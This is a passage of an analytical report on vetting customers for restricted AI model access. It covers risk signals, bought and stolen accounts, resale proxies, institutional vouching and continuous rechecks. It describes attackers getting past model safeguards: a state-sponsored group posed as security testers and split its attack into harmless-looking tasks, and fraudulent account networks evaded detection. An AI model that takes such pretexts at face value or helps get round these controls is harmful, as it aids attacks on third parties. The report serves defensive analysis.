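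Developers can raise the price of a fraudulently verified account by letting each person verify only once. The standard by Temoshok and colleagues allows a provider to search for an applicant's face among its existing customers, which would catch a banned user who returns under another name, or a stand-in who applies twice. The buyer then needs a new stand-in for each account, and willing people should be harder to find than document templates. The standard permits one wrong match per 1,000 searches and requires a human review before the provider refuses anyone because of a match. At that rate, the example programme's 20,000 applicants would produce about 20 wrong matches a year for staff to review, as many as there are hostile applicants. The developer or its contractor would also have to keep face data on every customer.

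## Payment history, account age and affiliation as signs of risk

After confirming an applicant's name, a vetter still has to judge what the applicant intends to do. Asking won't help much, because a hostile applicant will lie, so vetters look for facts that tend to go with good or bad intentions, such as how long someone has been a paying customer or where they work. Such a fact is a risk signal if it is more or less common among hostile applicants than among legitimate ones. Its value depends on how big that difference is and whether hostile applicants can spend money to remove it.

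### The arithmetic of a risk signal

In the example programme, 20 of the 20,000 applicants are hostile, so the odds that any one applicant is hostile are 1 to 999. Suppose 80% of legitimate applicants have paid for an account for at least six months, but only 20% of hostile ones have. Then four hostile applicants and 15,984 legitimate ones have this history, so the odds for an applicant who has it are about 1 to 4,000. Multiplying the starting odds by the likelihood ratio gives the same result more quickly. This ratio is the share of hostile applicants with the sign divided by the share of legitimate applicants with it, which here is 20% divided by 80%, or a quarter.

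The result changes if hostile applicants learn what the developer looks for and start buying it:

| Hostile applicants with the history | Odds of hostility among those who have it | Odds of hostility among those who lack it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (nobody buys it) | 1 to 3,996 | 1 to 250 |
| 60% (half of those without it buy it) | 1 to 1,332 | 1 to 500 |
| 80% (three quarters of those without it buy it) | 1 to 999 | 1 to 999 |
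| 100% (everyone without it buys it) | 1 to 799 | Nobody is hostile |

If 80% of hostile applicants have the history, the signal is worthless, because legitimate applicants have it just as often. If all hostile applicants have it, the signal is misleading, because everyone without the history is honest.

Even if nobody buys an account history, the lack of one would be a poor reason to refuse people. A developer that turned away everyone without the history would stop 16 hostile applicants and about 4,000 legitimate ones, ten times as many legitimate applicants as the example programme refuses. It would do better to use the signal to choose which applications to check more closely.

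Three independent signals that each cut the odds of misuse to a quarter would together cut them from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 64,000. But signals about an account are rarely independent. Someone who buys a two-year-old account with a verified owner and an unbroken payment record gets all three signals in one purchase, so the vetter should count them as one.

These percentages are invented, and a developer would struggle to replace them with real ones. It can measure how many of its ordinary customers have a payment history, but it can measure this only for the hostile customers it has caught. Those are probably the ones who took the least trouble to look legitimate, so a signal will seem to separate the two groups better than it does.

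### Payment history

A payment history is evidence that a bank or card company gave somebody a means of paying, and that nobody disputed the charges. The developer benefits indirectly from whatever checks the bank made. But plenty of honest people have no such history, including students on free plans, engineers whose employers pay the bill and researchers whose local cards the developer doesn't accept. A hostile applicant who plans ahead can build a genuine history, and six months of it costs $120 if a subscription is $20 a month.

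Payment details can reveal that one organisation runs many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. The accounts used by DeepSeek, one of the three, shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns, which suggested coordination.

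Suppose that 30% of hostile applicants, but only 1% of legitimate ones, pay with a card that also pays for an apparently unrelated account. In the example programme, this would flag six hostile applicants and about 200 legitimate ones a year. That is a strong signal, because it raises the chance that an applicant is hostile from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 34. But most of the people flagged would be legitimate, such as a professor who puts her students' subscriptions on one card. The cases would be few enough for staff to look into each one before refusing anybody.

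Checking for shared payment cards works only against groups, because a lone applicant with one account shares a card with no one else. Groups can also avoid the check by using virtual cards, since an issuer can generate card numbers on demand and every account can have its own. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a later campaign by operators affiliated with Alibaba, whose first pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts used disposable email addresses and virtual cards.

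### Account age

Account age is how long an account has been open without the developer closing it. A hospital security team that first tries a model in the week after a break-in will have new accounts, and so will many students.

A hostile applicant can buy an old account. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026), a survey of websites that advertise accounts for sale, lists a shop that charges $9 for a new X account and $20 for an old one. The difference is the same $11 per account for buyers of five. Another shop sells TikTok accounts, apparently including ones that have passed China's real-name check, for about $3.20. A third offers accounts for AI products including ChatGPT, Gemini and Cursor.

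These prices are a rough guide to what a hostile applicant would pay. DomainTools recorded advertised prices and doesn't report buying anything, and none of the prices is for an account with approved access to a restricted model. There are also fewer sellers than sites. DomainTools' *Account Trafficking Websites in December 2024* (2025) found 128 domains with nearly identical websites that linked to one another, probably to raise a main site's search ranking.

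Sellers can get old accounts by opening new ones and leaving them idle, or by stealing accounts that are in use. DomainTools suggests a warning sign for each method. An idle account may suddenly start sending requests in bulk. A stolen account may log in from a new region on a new device and then immediately change its recovery email. A researcher who moves abroad for a new job might do much the same, so DomainTools recommends asking for further proof of identity when this happens.

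A vetter learns more from how somebody has used an account than from its age. A year of ordinary bug fixing is some evidence that the owner is a programmer, and someone who bought the account would have to keep working in the same way to avoid standing out. But this evidence is becoming easier to fake, because an AI agent could do the same work.

### Affiliation that an applicant only claims

An applicant's employer seems more informative about risk than a payment card or an account's age, because employers hire, supervise and dismiss people. But this helps a vetter only if the applicant really works there.

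Anyone can easily claim an affiliation in a prompt. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude to attack roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Claude's training should have made it refuse, but the attackers told it that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was taking part in defensive testing. They also split the attack into technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. The deception worked long enough for the campaign to start, and Anthropic noticed the attackers only because the attack continued.

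A user's claim to be a penetration tester has a likelihood ratio of about 1, since real penetration testers describe their work in the same words. In its 2026 report, Anthropic describes a user who posed as a manufacturer in the US defence sector while using Claude to draft specifications for an anti-torpedo weapon. Anthropic believes the user was associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer. A purchasing manager at a Moscow design bureau claimed that magnetometers he was trying to import were for civilian biomedical work, but his own briefings described the scheme as a way around European trade controls.

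If a model gave attack help only to accounts whose employer the developer had confirmed, the espionage group's story would not have been enough to get that help. But this depends on how strong the confirmation is. An institutional email address, which Carter and Butchello accept as one sign of affiliation, shows only that somebody controls an address at that institution. One of the shops in the DomainTools survey sells accounts on American university domains. Graduates may keep their addresses after they leave, and an honest independent researcher may never have had one.

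Developers also give people a reason to lie about their affiliation when they offer certain groups easier access. In February 2026 Anthropic strengthened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, because those were the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.

### Affiliation that is genuine

A genuine affiliation does not rule out misuse. Anthropic identified two members of a Chinese-speaking hacking group as computing undergraduates at a university in Hunan. One had been an intern at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing for an offensive security role at another. The group targeted roughly 50 organisations and stole students' personal data from an education company and citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Anyone who had checked the two members' enrolment or the internship would have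 found that both were real.

A professional record doesn't rule out misuse either. One suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and extorts its owners, claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies he had broken into. Anthropic doesn't say that it confirmed the payments. If they were real, he could have shown a vetter that companies had paid him for finding security flaws.

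In biology, affiliation can raise suspicion as well as lower it. Anthropic investigated a grant application for work that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilian researchers but planned to do the work at a military research institute, which was part of what worried Anthropic. But a link to a state institution is weak evidence of hostility. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

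Another researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher worked at a credible institution but reached Claude through a rented American server and an anonymous email service. This concealment looks suspicious, but Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in the researcher's region, so even a harmless scientist would have had to hide to use it. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists in its biology cases intended harm.

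Scientists may not know what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work. A vetter could have found one of these researchers honest and approved them, and the weapons programme would still have benefited, so the vetter would have had to examine the institution and the project as well as the person.

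Anthropic concludes from these cases that safe access to advanced biology models will require information about accounts and institutions. But some of the researchers whose work worried Anthropic were at credible institutions, so a developer also needs to know what an institution does with its results.

### Institutions that vouch for their researchers

Feldman and colleagues propose giving institutions a more active part. A researcher who wants to use a biology model would apply through her university, company or laboratory instead of directly to the developer. The institution would confirm her identity and role and vouch for the proposed use. The developer would keep a list of institutions it trusts to do this, with requirements that depend on the model. A small protein model might require little, while a model that designs whole genomes might be open only to institutions that have shown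 they can oversee such work, for example through a biosafety committee or a good compliance record.

A user who misused the model would lose access, and an institution that kept vouching for such users could lose access for all its users. Developers would share lists of the people and institutions they had removed, to keep them from moving to another provider. A researcher without an institution could ask one to sponsor her.

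The proposal assumes that an institution knows its researchers better than a developer does. This is plausible for a laboratory of ten people, where the head sees everyone's work, but less so for a university with 5,000 researchers, where the person who signs the form may never have met the applicant. Universities also choose researchers mainly for their competence, and a hostile researcher can be very competent. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that the institution can't see how a researcher uses the model, so they want the developer to monitor use as well.

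Vouching also requires the institution to be genuine. Feldman and colleagues concede that a well-resourced state could set up a front institution, but reply that banks have found ways to detect criminals who hide behind complicated ownership. That is somewhat reassuring, but ownership can be well hidden. According to Anthropic, the Chinese AI company MiniMax offered access to American models through a shell company with no obvious links to it.

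The threat of losing access should make institutions more careful, but only if they believe the developer would carry it out. Cutting off a whole university would punish thousands of people who had done nothing wrong, and the developer would lose a customer. The threat would also give a university that discovered misuse a reason to keep quiet about it. Developers could reduce this problem by punishing concealment more severely than misuse that the institution reports promptly.

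Feldman and colleagues expect developers to like the proposal partly because it reduces their exposure to risk. A developer that can pass responsibility to a university has less reason to check the university's vetting. An argument that misuse risk is low depends on how many hostile people get access, regardless of who is to blame for approving them.

Feldman and colleagues would also treat an institution's refusal to sponsor someone as a sign of risk. This is probably a weak signal, since a busy department might refuse just to avoid the paperwork.

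### What vetting for dangerous pathogens catches

The United States already uses a similar arrangement for laboratory work on certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, including the bacterium that causes anthrax. Feldman and colleagues cite this arrangement, the Federal Select Agent Program, as a precedent. The program registers institutions and approves the people who work with these materials. Each institution identifies who has a legitimate need for access, and the FBI checks them.

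The Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments* states that the aim is to keep the materials from people "who might intend to misuse them". The check is narrower than that aim, since the program's *Responsible Official Resource Manual* describes it as an "electronic records check" for legal grounds to refuse access.

The FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024) lists the legal grounds for exclusion. They cover people convicted of or under indictment for a crime that carries more than a year in prison, fugitives, users of illegal drugs, people in the country unlawfully, people with a dishonourable military discharge and members of terrorist organisations. The law also excludes people who have been committed to a mental institution, most citizens of countries that the US government lists as sponsors of terrorism, and anyone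 whom a federal agency reasonably suspects of terrorism, of involvement with a violent organisation or of being a foreign agent.

FBI analysts search criminal, immigration and military records, Canadian police data and classified databases. They keep monitoring people after approval and receive an automatic notice if one of them is arrested. An AI developer has no access to most of these records, but a government helping with the vetting could search them.

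By July 2024 the FBI had completed 88,536 assessments and found grounds to restrict 500 people, or about one in 177. These figures don't show how many hostile applicants passed. Many of the 500 were probably harmless, because people can fail for using marijuana in the past year, even in a state where it is legal. A scientist with a clean record who has decided to kill people will pass unless an agency already suspects him.

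In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program carried out 196 inspections and referred 14 security matters to the FBI, but suspended or revoked none of its 230 registrations. It says that laboratories generally complied with the rules. The threat of losing registration may keep them careful, or regulators may seldom carry it out. An AI developer that relied on the threat of revoking access would have the same difficulty showing that it worked.

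The anthrax letters of 2001 are the best-known attack by an apparent insider. Spores posted to American news organisations and two senators killed five people and made 17 others ill. The US Justice Department closed the case in 2010, concluding that Bruce Ivins, a scientist who had spent years working on anthrax vaccines at an Army laboratory, had acted alone. He had killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. A panel of the National Academies found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

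The FBI's checks on individual scientists began after the attacks, so the letters don't show that the checks failed. But if the Justice Department was right, the checks would probably not have stopped him. He had a real job, a legitimate need for the material and no known criminal conviction. Investigators later described a long history of psychiatric treatment, but treatment alone is not a ground for refusal. It would also be a poor signal, because many people receive it and hardly any of them are dangerous.

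A records check can miss things that colleagues would notice, such as threats or a sudden change in behaviour. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*, people with access to materials in some laboratories must also join their institution's own suitability assessment programme. Anyone without approval needs an escort in those areas. Someone who uses an AI model alone at home has no colleagues to notice warning signs, but the developer can see every request he makes, whereas a laboratory can't see what a scientist thinks or reads.

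### A hostile employee of a genuine firm

Suppose a penetration tester has worked for a real security firm for six years and now plans to sell access to a client's network to extortionists. The firm has paid its bills on time, has an old account and holds a recognised accreditation. His certificates are real, and his manager sincerely vouches for him. Each of these signals has a likelihood ratio of about 1, because his honest colleagues are just as likely to have them. Several, such as the payment history and the accreditation, give no evidence about him because they are facts about the firm.

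Insiders like him limit how low the false-negative rate can go. If three of the 20 hostile applicants are real employees of real firms, and vetting can't distinguish them from their colleagues, the rate can't fall below 15%, however well the developer detects forgers and front companies. The example programme's 5% rate is possible only if at most one hostile applicant in 20 is an undetectable insider.

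When a developer approves a whole organisation, it gives access to people whom nobody has assessed individually. If one user in 10,000 was hostile, the earlier example of 300 firms that each fill 75 seats would include about two hostile users, even if the developer had correctly judged every firm to be genuine.

Background checks would catch the tester only if he had a record. His employer might know that he is in debt or has a grievance, but has a commercial reason not to tell the developer. The most useful evidence is probably whether his use of the model fits his assigned work. Anthropic already requires in-house testing teams to confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance. If a firm also gave the developer a list of approved targets, monitoring could flag an attack on anything else.

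This would not help if he attacked a client that his firm was testing at the time, because the target would be on the list. He might do the authorised work with the model and misuse the results later. Feldman and colleagues propose monitoring that adds up small warning signs over time and sends them to a human reviewer. They admit that slow, careful misuse would be hard to detect, and that no access control fully solves the insider problem. Fast misuse is also a problem in security work. In one break-in that Anthropic investigated, the attacker went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours, so a review the next morning would have been too late.

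A firm could require a second employee to approve each new target before the model will attack it. A hostile tester would then need to deceive or recruit a colleague, which is harder than passing a background check. This protects against one hostile employee, but not against hostile owners.

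## Account takeover, sharing and resale after approval

The custody premise, that access stays with the customers the developer vetted, fails when somebody else uses that access. A hostile employee of a genuine firm is a different case, because the developer meant the firm to have access. Somebody else can get access in four ways, which differ mainly in the account holder's role.

| How access moves | Account holder | Most useful defence |
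|---|---|---|
| Takeover | A victim, whose login or key a thief has copied | Credentials that expire quickly or work on only one device |
| Sharing | Careless, like a tester who lends a colleague her key | A separate login for each person |
| Resale | Complicit, and usually paid | Monitoring for use that doesn't fit one customer, and penalties |
| Bulk accounts | A reseller, who opened the accounts in order to sell access | Checks at sign-up, and searches for accounts that act together |

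A defence against account takeover may do nothing against sharing or resale. A hardware security key keeps out a thief who has the owner's password, but an owner who sells her account can send the key to the buyer. A login alert warns the victim of a takeover, but a reseller who gets one learns only that the buyer has logged in.

### Why a stolen token passes for a login

When someone logs in to a website, the site checks a password and perhaps a second factor, such as a code from a phone. It then gives the browser a session token, a long string that the browser sends with every later request so that the user doesn't have to log in again for each page. A thief who copies the token doesn't need the password or the phone. He can load the token into his own browser, and the site treats him as the owner.

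Some sites use JSON web tokens, which contain the user's permissions and usually an expiry date, with a signature showing that the site issued them. Any of the site's servers can check the signature without consulting a central record, but then a stolen token generally works until it expires, even if the owner has reported the theft. Most of these tokens last between a few minutes and an hour. The browser gets new ones with a longer-lived refresh token, which malware can also steal.

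A program with an API key sends the key with each request instead of logging in, and anyone else who has the key can do the same. Programmers often keep keys in plain text in a settings file, and a key may have no expiry date.

Thieves collect tokens and keys with infostealers, malware that copies saved credentials from a computer. Okta, which sells login and identity software, describes an infected machine in Israel whose user had downloaded a doctored copy of the game Hearts of Iron IV. If a security researcher installed that copy on her work laptop, the malware would steal her open sessions however strong her login was. The thief can then use an "anti-detect" browser, which is built to use stolen session data without triggering security controls, and route his traffic through a server near her. A site that checks for logins from two distant places in quick succession would not flag him.

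### Stolen tokens and the bills that reveal them

On 2 August 2026, someone released a batch of infostealer data on Telegram for free, a common way to advertise paid subscriptions. Okta found that it covered 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries and contained thousands of unexpired session tokens. About 94% of the unexpired tokens in its main count were for Google and Microsoft, where one login covers email, documents and other services as well as AI. Anthropic accounted for 164 unexpired tokens. Okta also found 2,937 encrypted login tokens, most of them OpenAI's, and 24 working API keys for four AI services, including OpenAI and Google's Gemini.

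Okta doesn't report logging in with any of the session tokens, so some may not have worked. An employer may have noticed the theft and closed the sessions, or may accept connections only from its own network. But this was one small batch that the sellers gave away, and paying customers presumably get more. The data can't show what share of AI accounts thieves take over in a year, because nobody knows how many AI customers could have ended up in this batch.

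Thefts of AI access lead to heavy use. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes a software architect who received a bill for $25,000 that he had not run up, and an organisation whose bill reached nearly $1 million before it contained the fraud. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that Google's security teams investigated cases on three continents and found that some victims incurred more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day.

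Stolen access also supports attacks on other people. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* that the security company Bitsight found stolen AI keys powering an autonomous hacking tool sold on criminal forums. The key's owner pays for the hacking, and the developer's logs record it under the owner's account. Kirk notes that this makes it much harder for investigators to trace an attack to its source.

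Most of these thefts were discovered because they ran up enormous bills. The novice in the earlier example, who needs 100 dangerous answers, would add very little to anyone's bill, so reported cases probably under-represent the careful thieves who matter most to a misuse argument. Spending caps, which OpenAI and Anthropic let customers set on their keys, limit the losses from a thief who resells access but would hardly affect the novice.

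### Sharing within an organisation

People usually start sharing keys for convenience. For example, an approved tester may give her key to a colleague who is still waiting for approval. OpenAI advises teams not to share personal keys and to create a separate key for each project, with its own spending limit and usage record. This helps the company find which project misused the model, but several people may still hold the same project key.

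A developer's own product can also give access to more people than the vetting justified. When Anthropic approves an organisation on its Team plan for Defense Access, the approval covers every user, and an administrator can't limit it to the security staff. An accountant therefore gets fewer blocks, just as a malware analyst does. On the larger Enterprise plan, an administrator assigns access by role, and Anthropic recommends giving it only to people who do security work.

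Most people who borrow a colleague's access are probably harmless, but if one of them misuses it, the records will identify the colleague instead. Sharing a key also creates more copies that infostealer malware could steal.

### Resale through a proxy

Resellers run a large trade in access to American models for people who can't buy it directly or want it cheaper. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes the Chinese trade, whose operators call their services "transfer stations". A customer changes one setting so that his software sends requests to the station's server instead of Anthropic's. The station forwards each request through an account it controls and passes back the answer. The customer pays in yuan, sometimes only a tenth of the official price.

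The stations get their accounts from several sources. Some merchants register accounts in bulk to collect free credits, some people sell quota they haven't used, and some stations divide one $200 subscription among several customers. Other accounts are paid for with stolen credit cards. If Anthropic asks for a passport and a selfie, recruiters can pay someone in a poorer country to provide them. Few participants run the whole chain, so when a developer closes one station, its suppliers and customers remain, and a replacement can be running within hours.

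Qian relied partly on informal conversations, and *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, a summary of her report, cautions that some claims lack independent verification. But other evidence shows that such services have real customers. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* describes Poison Claude, a reseller that pooled cloud accounts with free credits and charged customers 5–15% of the official price. Its operators accidentally exposed a status page that listed 881 users, 872 of them active. The page didn't define "active", so the 872 may include people who rarely used the service.

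Most customers of these services probably want cheap help with ordinary programming. But resellers have no reason to vet anyone, which weakens the argument that misuse risk is low. Reselling also weakens the developer's other defences. The developer sees the transfer station's internet address instead of the customer's, and one account may carry requests from many people, or many accounts may carry the requests of one. Bans also become much less effective. In the earlier example, bans delayed the novice by up to 126 days. A transfer station would move him to another account from its pool, and he might not notice the ban. He would still face classifier blocks unless the station had obtained an account with those blocks removed.

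In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied similar services, which they call shadow APIs. They searched the published code behind papers from two major AI conferences and found that 21 of the 92 projects that used a commercial model through an API went through a shadow API. They then traced the addresses of those shadow APIs to other projects and found 17 services in use across 187 academic papers. People who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of the services, and 11 used free software for pooling and redistributing access. The customers include respectable researchers, so a developer can't treat use of a reseller as a sign of hostility.

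Resellers don't always supply the model they advertise. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 model offerings from three of the services with a technique that identifies a model from its answers, and 11 failed. On a set of medical questions, one Gemini model scored 83.82% through Google and about 37% through the three services. The technique is probabilistic, and the other 14 services may be more honest or less. Still, a reseller's advertisement for a restricted model is weak evidence that the reseller has it, since some would probably supply a cheaper model instead.

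### Accounts opened in bulk

Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese AI companies had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of fewer than 700 per account. A limit on each account's use would therefore have done little unless it was strict enough to annoy ordinary customers. According to Anthropic, one proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers to make them harder to spot. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it.

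Anthropic caught the campaigns because large numbers of accounts were sending similar requests. One hostile person who rents a single account from the same network would leave no such pattern. Bulk buyers could also use new models soon after release. When Anthropic released a model while MiniMax, one of the three companies, was still collecting answers, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

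Checks at sign-up are the natural defence against bulk accounts. At an AI video company that offered free trials, Okta recorded more than 105,000 automated sign-up attempts from 251 internet addresses. Okta gives the period as one month in one description and three years in another, so the rate was either thousands of attempts a day or fewer than 100. Okta recommends requiring a passkey, a cryptographic credential that replaces the password, for every new account. It has not yet seen passkeys in any sign-up fraud it tracks, though this may be because few services require them.

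### The reported breach of Mythos Preview

All these cases involve ordinary accounts, which almost anybody can open, and none of the reports describes a stolen or resold trusted-access account. This is only mildly reassuring, because trusted-access programmes began in 2026, their members are few compared with all AI customers, and a developer that discovered such a theft might not publish it. Anthropic also didn't say whether any of the fraudulent accounts opened through its security research programmes had lighter blocks.

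The closest thing to a known breach happened in April 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it, although only selected organisations were supposed to have it. The group got access partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, adds that they guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company.

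Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment, and that nothing indicated the activity had gone further. It did not confirm the details. But the group supported its account with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), so outsiders very likely did use the model. There is less evidence for the claim by Bloomberg's source that the group wasn't using it for cybersecurity.

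The contractor belonged to the group, so no stranger stole this access. A hardware key would not have stopped somebody who could log in legitimately, and Anthropic's vetting of the selected organisations did not apply to a vendor's staff. The group still had access when Bloomberg reported on it, so Anthropic had apparently either not noticed or not yet managed to shut them out.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such a leak was "bound to happen". About 40 companies had the model, and he thought that thousands of people at those companies probably had it too. His reasoning about the numbers is sound, since each additional person is another chance for a leak. He also inferred that China must already have the model if a random forum did, but he offered no evidence for that.

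### Handovers in the example programme

The example programme approves about 19,580 legitimate applicants a year and mistakenly approves one hostile applicant. If 0.1% of the legitimate accounts change hands during the year through theft, lending or sale, that is about 20 accounts. The 0.1% is invented, like the programme's other numbers, but it shows that even a low rate of transfer after approval can outweigh the errors made at entry.

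How much these handovers matter depends on who receives the accounts:

| Share of new holders who are hostile | Hostile people who get in through a handover | Total, with the one missed at entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000, as among applicants | 0.02 | about 1 |
| 1 in 20 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 in 4 | 5 | 6 |
| All of them | 20 | 21 |

The lowest share is probably about right for colleagues who lend each other keys, but it would be much too low for people who pay extra for an account with the blocks removed or pick one out of a batch of stolen credentials.

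The programme also refuses 19 hostile applicants a year, and 20 accounts are enough to give each of them one. If all 19 bought or stole an account, the tier would contain 20 hostile people, as many as if the programme had approved everybody. Verification would have achieved nothing except making them spend some time and money.

Halving the false-negative rate to 2.5% would keep out one more hostile applicant every two years. If one new holder in four is hostile, halving the number of handovers would keep out between two and three hostile holders a year. To decide where to focus its effort, a developer would need to estimate its real handover rate, which it could do in part by searching leaked infostealer data for its approved customers' tokens.

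How long the new holder keeps the access also matters. A hostile applicant who was approved may keep it for a year or more, while a thief loses it when the stolen credential expires. Twenty thieves with seven days each have 140 days of access in total, less than half of what the approved applicant has in a year. The novice who asks five dangerous questions a day would get 35 of his 100 answers in a week. A thief who wants a working exploit needs far less time, and the attacker in the cloud break-in described earlier took about three hours.

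### Current rules for approved accounts

OpenAI has concentrated on securing the login. *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) describes a setting that turns off passwords, shortens sessions, sends an alert at each login and blocks account recovery by email or text message. In April, OpenAI said that individuals with access to its most permissive security models would have to use the setting from June. In July, it added a hardware requirement for all individual members from 1 September, as Biometric Update reported in *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Existing members eventually had until 1 October.

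To meet the requirement, a member registers a physical device that holds a private key. At login, OpenAI's site sends the device a challenge, which the device signs without revealing the key, so an attacker who sets up a fake login page gets nothing they can reuse. OpenAI also checks the device's model at registration and rejects passkeys stored on a phone or in a password manager, since the owner might be able to copy them. Someone who loses every device can recover the account with a saved recovery key, but has to wait 48 hours, which gives the real owner time to notice if a thief is trying to get in.

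Strong authentication protects the login, but Okta points out that it doesn't stop someone who has stolen a session token or an API key. The shorter sessions therefore probably do more against infostealers than the hardware key does. A newer technique, device-bound session credentials, ties the session to one computer, so a copied token fails anywhere else. Chrome 145 for Windows, released in March 2026, can support it, but each website has to adopt it too. Even then, malware that controls the owner's computer could send requests from there.

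OpenAI has a separate process for organisations. In April they could simply attest that their staff used phishing-resistant logins. For GPT-6 Cyber, its most restricted security model, OpenAI also accepts API requests only from approved internet addresses. This is a strong defence against a stolen key, because the thief would have to use it from inside the customer's network.

Anthropic has gone further in limiting API keys. Until 15 December 2026, customers with Defense Access may use keys that expire within seven days. From that date they can't use keys, and they must have phishing-resistant logins. The Red Team and Specialized tiers already require customers to turn keys off. Anthropic recommends workload identity federation, in which a program proves which system it is running on and receives a short-lived credential, so there is no permanent key in a settings file for an infostealer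 to copy.

Anthropic's software enforces some of these rules. A workspace, the part of a developer account that holds the access, stays inactive until its settings meet the tier's requirements. The two higher tiers also require company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic, but the organisation only has to attest that it has them, as with background checks. A safety case can rely on the software checks much more than on the attestations, which depend on the customer's honesty and diligence.

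OpenAI's terms for organisations cover some risks that software can't. They prohibit customers from sharing approved credentials with outsiders or selling access to them without written consent. The customer is responsible for everything anyone does with its credentials and must report suspected unauthorised use immediately. If misuse leads to claims by third parties, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, without the usual limits on liability. This gives an established security firm a strong reason to protect its credentials, but a shell company with no assets can ignore it. The reporting requirement also doesn't help if a firm hasn't noticed that its credentials were stolen.

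### Vetting once and vetting continuously

A developer that vets customers once relies on its original decision for as long as the account exists. Continuous vetting means checking again after approval, but developers differ in what they recheck and what prompts them to do it:

| Recheck | Trigger | Who it would catch | Who it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account security, for individuals at OpenAI | The member turns off a required setting or removes the hardware key | A buyer who replaces the seller's key with an unapproved login | A buyer who leaves the settings alone |
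| Identity, for individuals at OpenAI | The member has lost access over account security, or OpenAI finds a fault in its earlier check | A thief or buyer without the owner's face and passport | A buyer whose seller repeats the check for him |
| Keys and number of users, at Anthropic | Settings or user numbers break the tier's limits | An organisation that adds too many people | Two people who share one login |
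| Application details, for organisations at OpenAI | The customer reports a change, or OpenAI asks for documents | An honest firm whose work has changed | A firm that lies again |
| Use of the model, at both | Activity appears to break the rules | A thief who attacks openly | A reseller whose customers ask for permitted work |

Only the check on application details comes close to repeating the original vetting. Anthropic reserves the right to review, narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies, but its published rules set no expiry date for approvals. AI developers also receive no equivalent of the FBI's automatic notice when someone approved to handle dangerous pathogens is arrested.

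Annual renewal would help as far as each new check is independent of the last. Without renewal, the example programme has three hostile customers after three years. If every renewal independently caught 95% of them, it would have about one. But somebody who deceived the vetters with a false work history can submit the same history again, so the number would be closer to three unless the vetters looked at something new, such as what the customer had done with the model. At the same 2% error rate, the first annual renewal would also turn away about 390 legitimate customers, and the second, which would cover two years' approvals, about 775.

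Annual renewal does little to confirm that the approved customer still controls an account, because most thieves will be gone before the next renewal. An AI developer needs to recheck the customer when something changes, such as when a login from a new device is followed by a different kind of work. Okta sells a product that reassesses a session, and can end it, when the device or internet address changes. The developer could ask for a new selfie at that point and compare it with the one from the original application. This should stop most thieves, but it would also interrupt honest customers who travel or buy a new laptop.

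A transfer station is harder to catch this way because all of its customers' requests arrive from the same server, so nothing appears to change. The content of the requests is better evidence. If an account that belongs to a single bug bounty hunter sends requests about dozens of unrelated codebases in five languages, several people are probably using it. Round-the-clock activity used to be a useful sign too, but an honest researcher may now leave AI agents running overnight.

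Unannounced selfie checks could make resale more expensive, even though a willing seller can pass them. A student who sold her identity for a single payment may not answer three months later, or may ask for more money. A reseller with 500 such accounts would have to keep 500 people available at short notice.

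## Stating and testing how many hostile customers get through

The 5% false-negative rate in the example programme is invented. A developer that wants to use a real rate in a misuse argument has to define exactly what the rate covers, then measure it without knowing which hostile customers passed verification.

### What a false-negative claim has to specify

A claim such as "our checks stop 95% of hostile applicants" leaves out who the applicants are. Suppose 20 hostile people apply each year. Fifteen are amateurs who never get through, four are criminals with forged documents who each have a 5% chance, and one is backed by a government and has an 80% chance. On average one of the 20 gets in each year, so the checks do stop 95%. But over many years, four-fifths of those who get in are backed by a government, and they can probably do the most harm.

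A claim about how many hostile customers get through needs to describe the adversary's skill, money and patience. Clymer and colleagues define the novices in their safety case as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. At the prices Resistant AI found, that budget would buy many forged documents, so even a claim limited to novices has to allow for document fraud.

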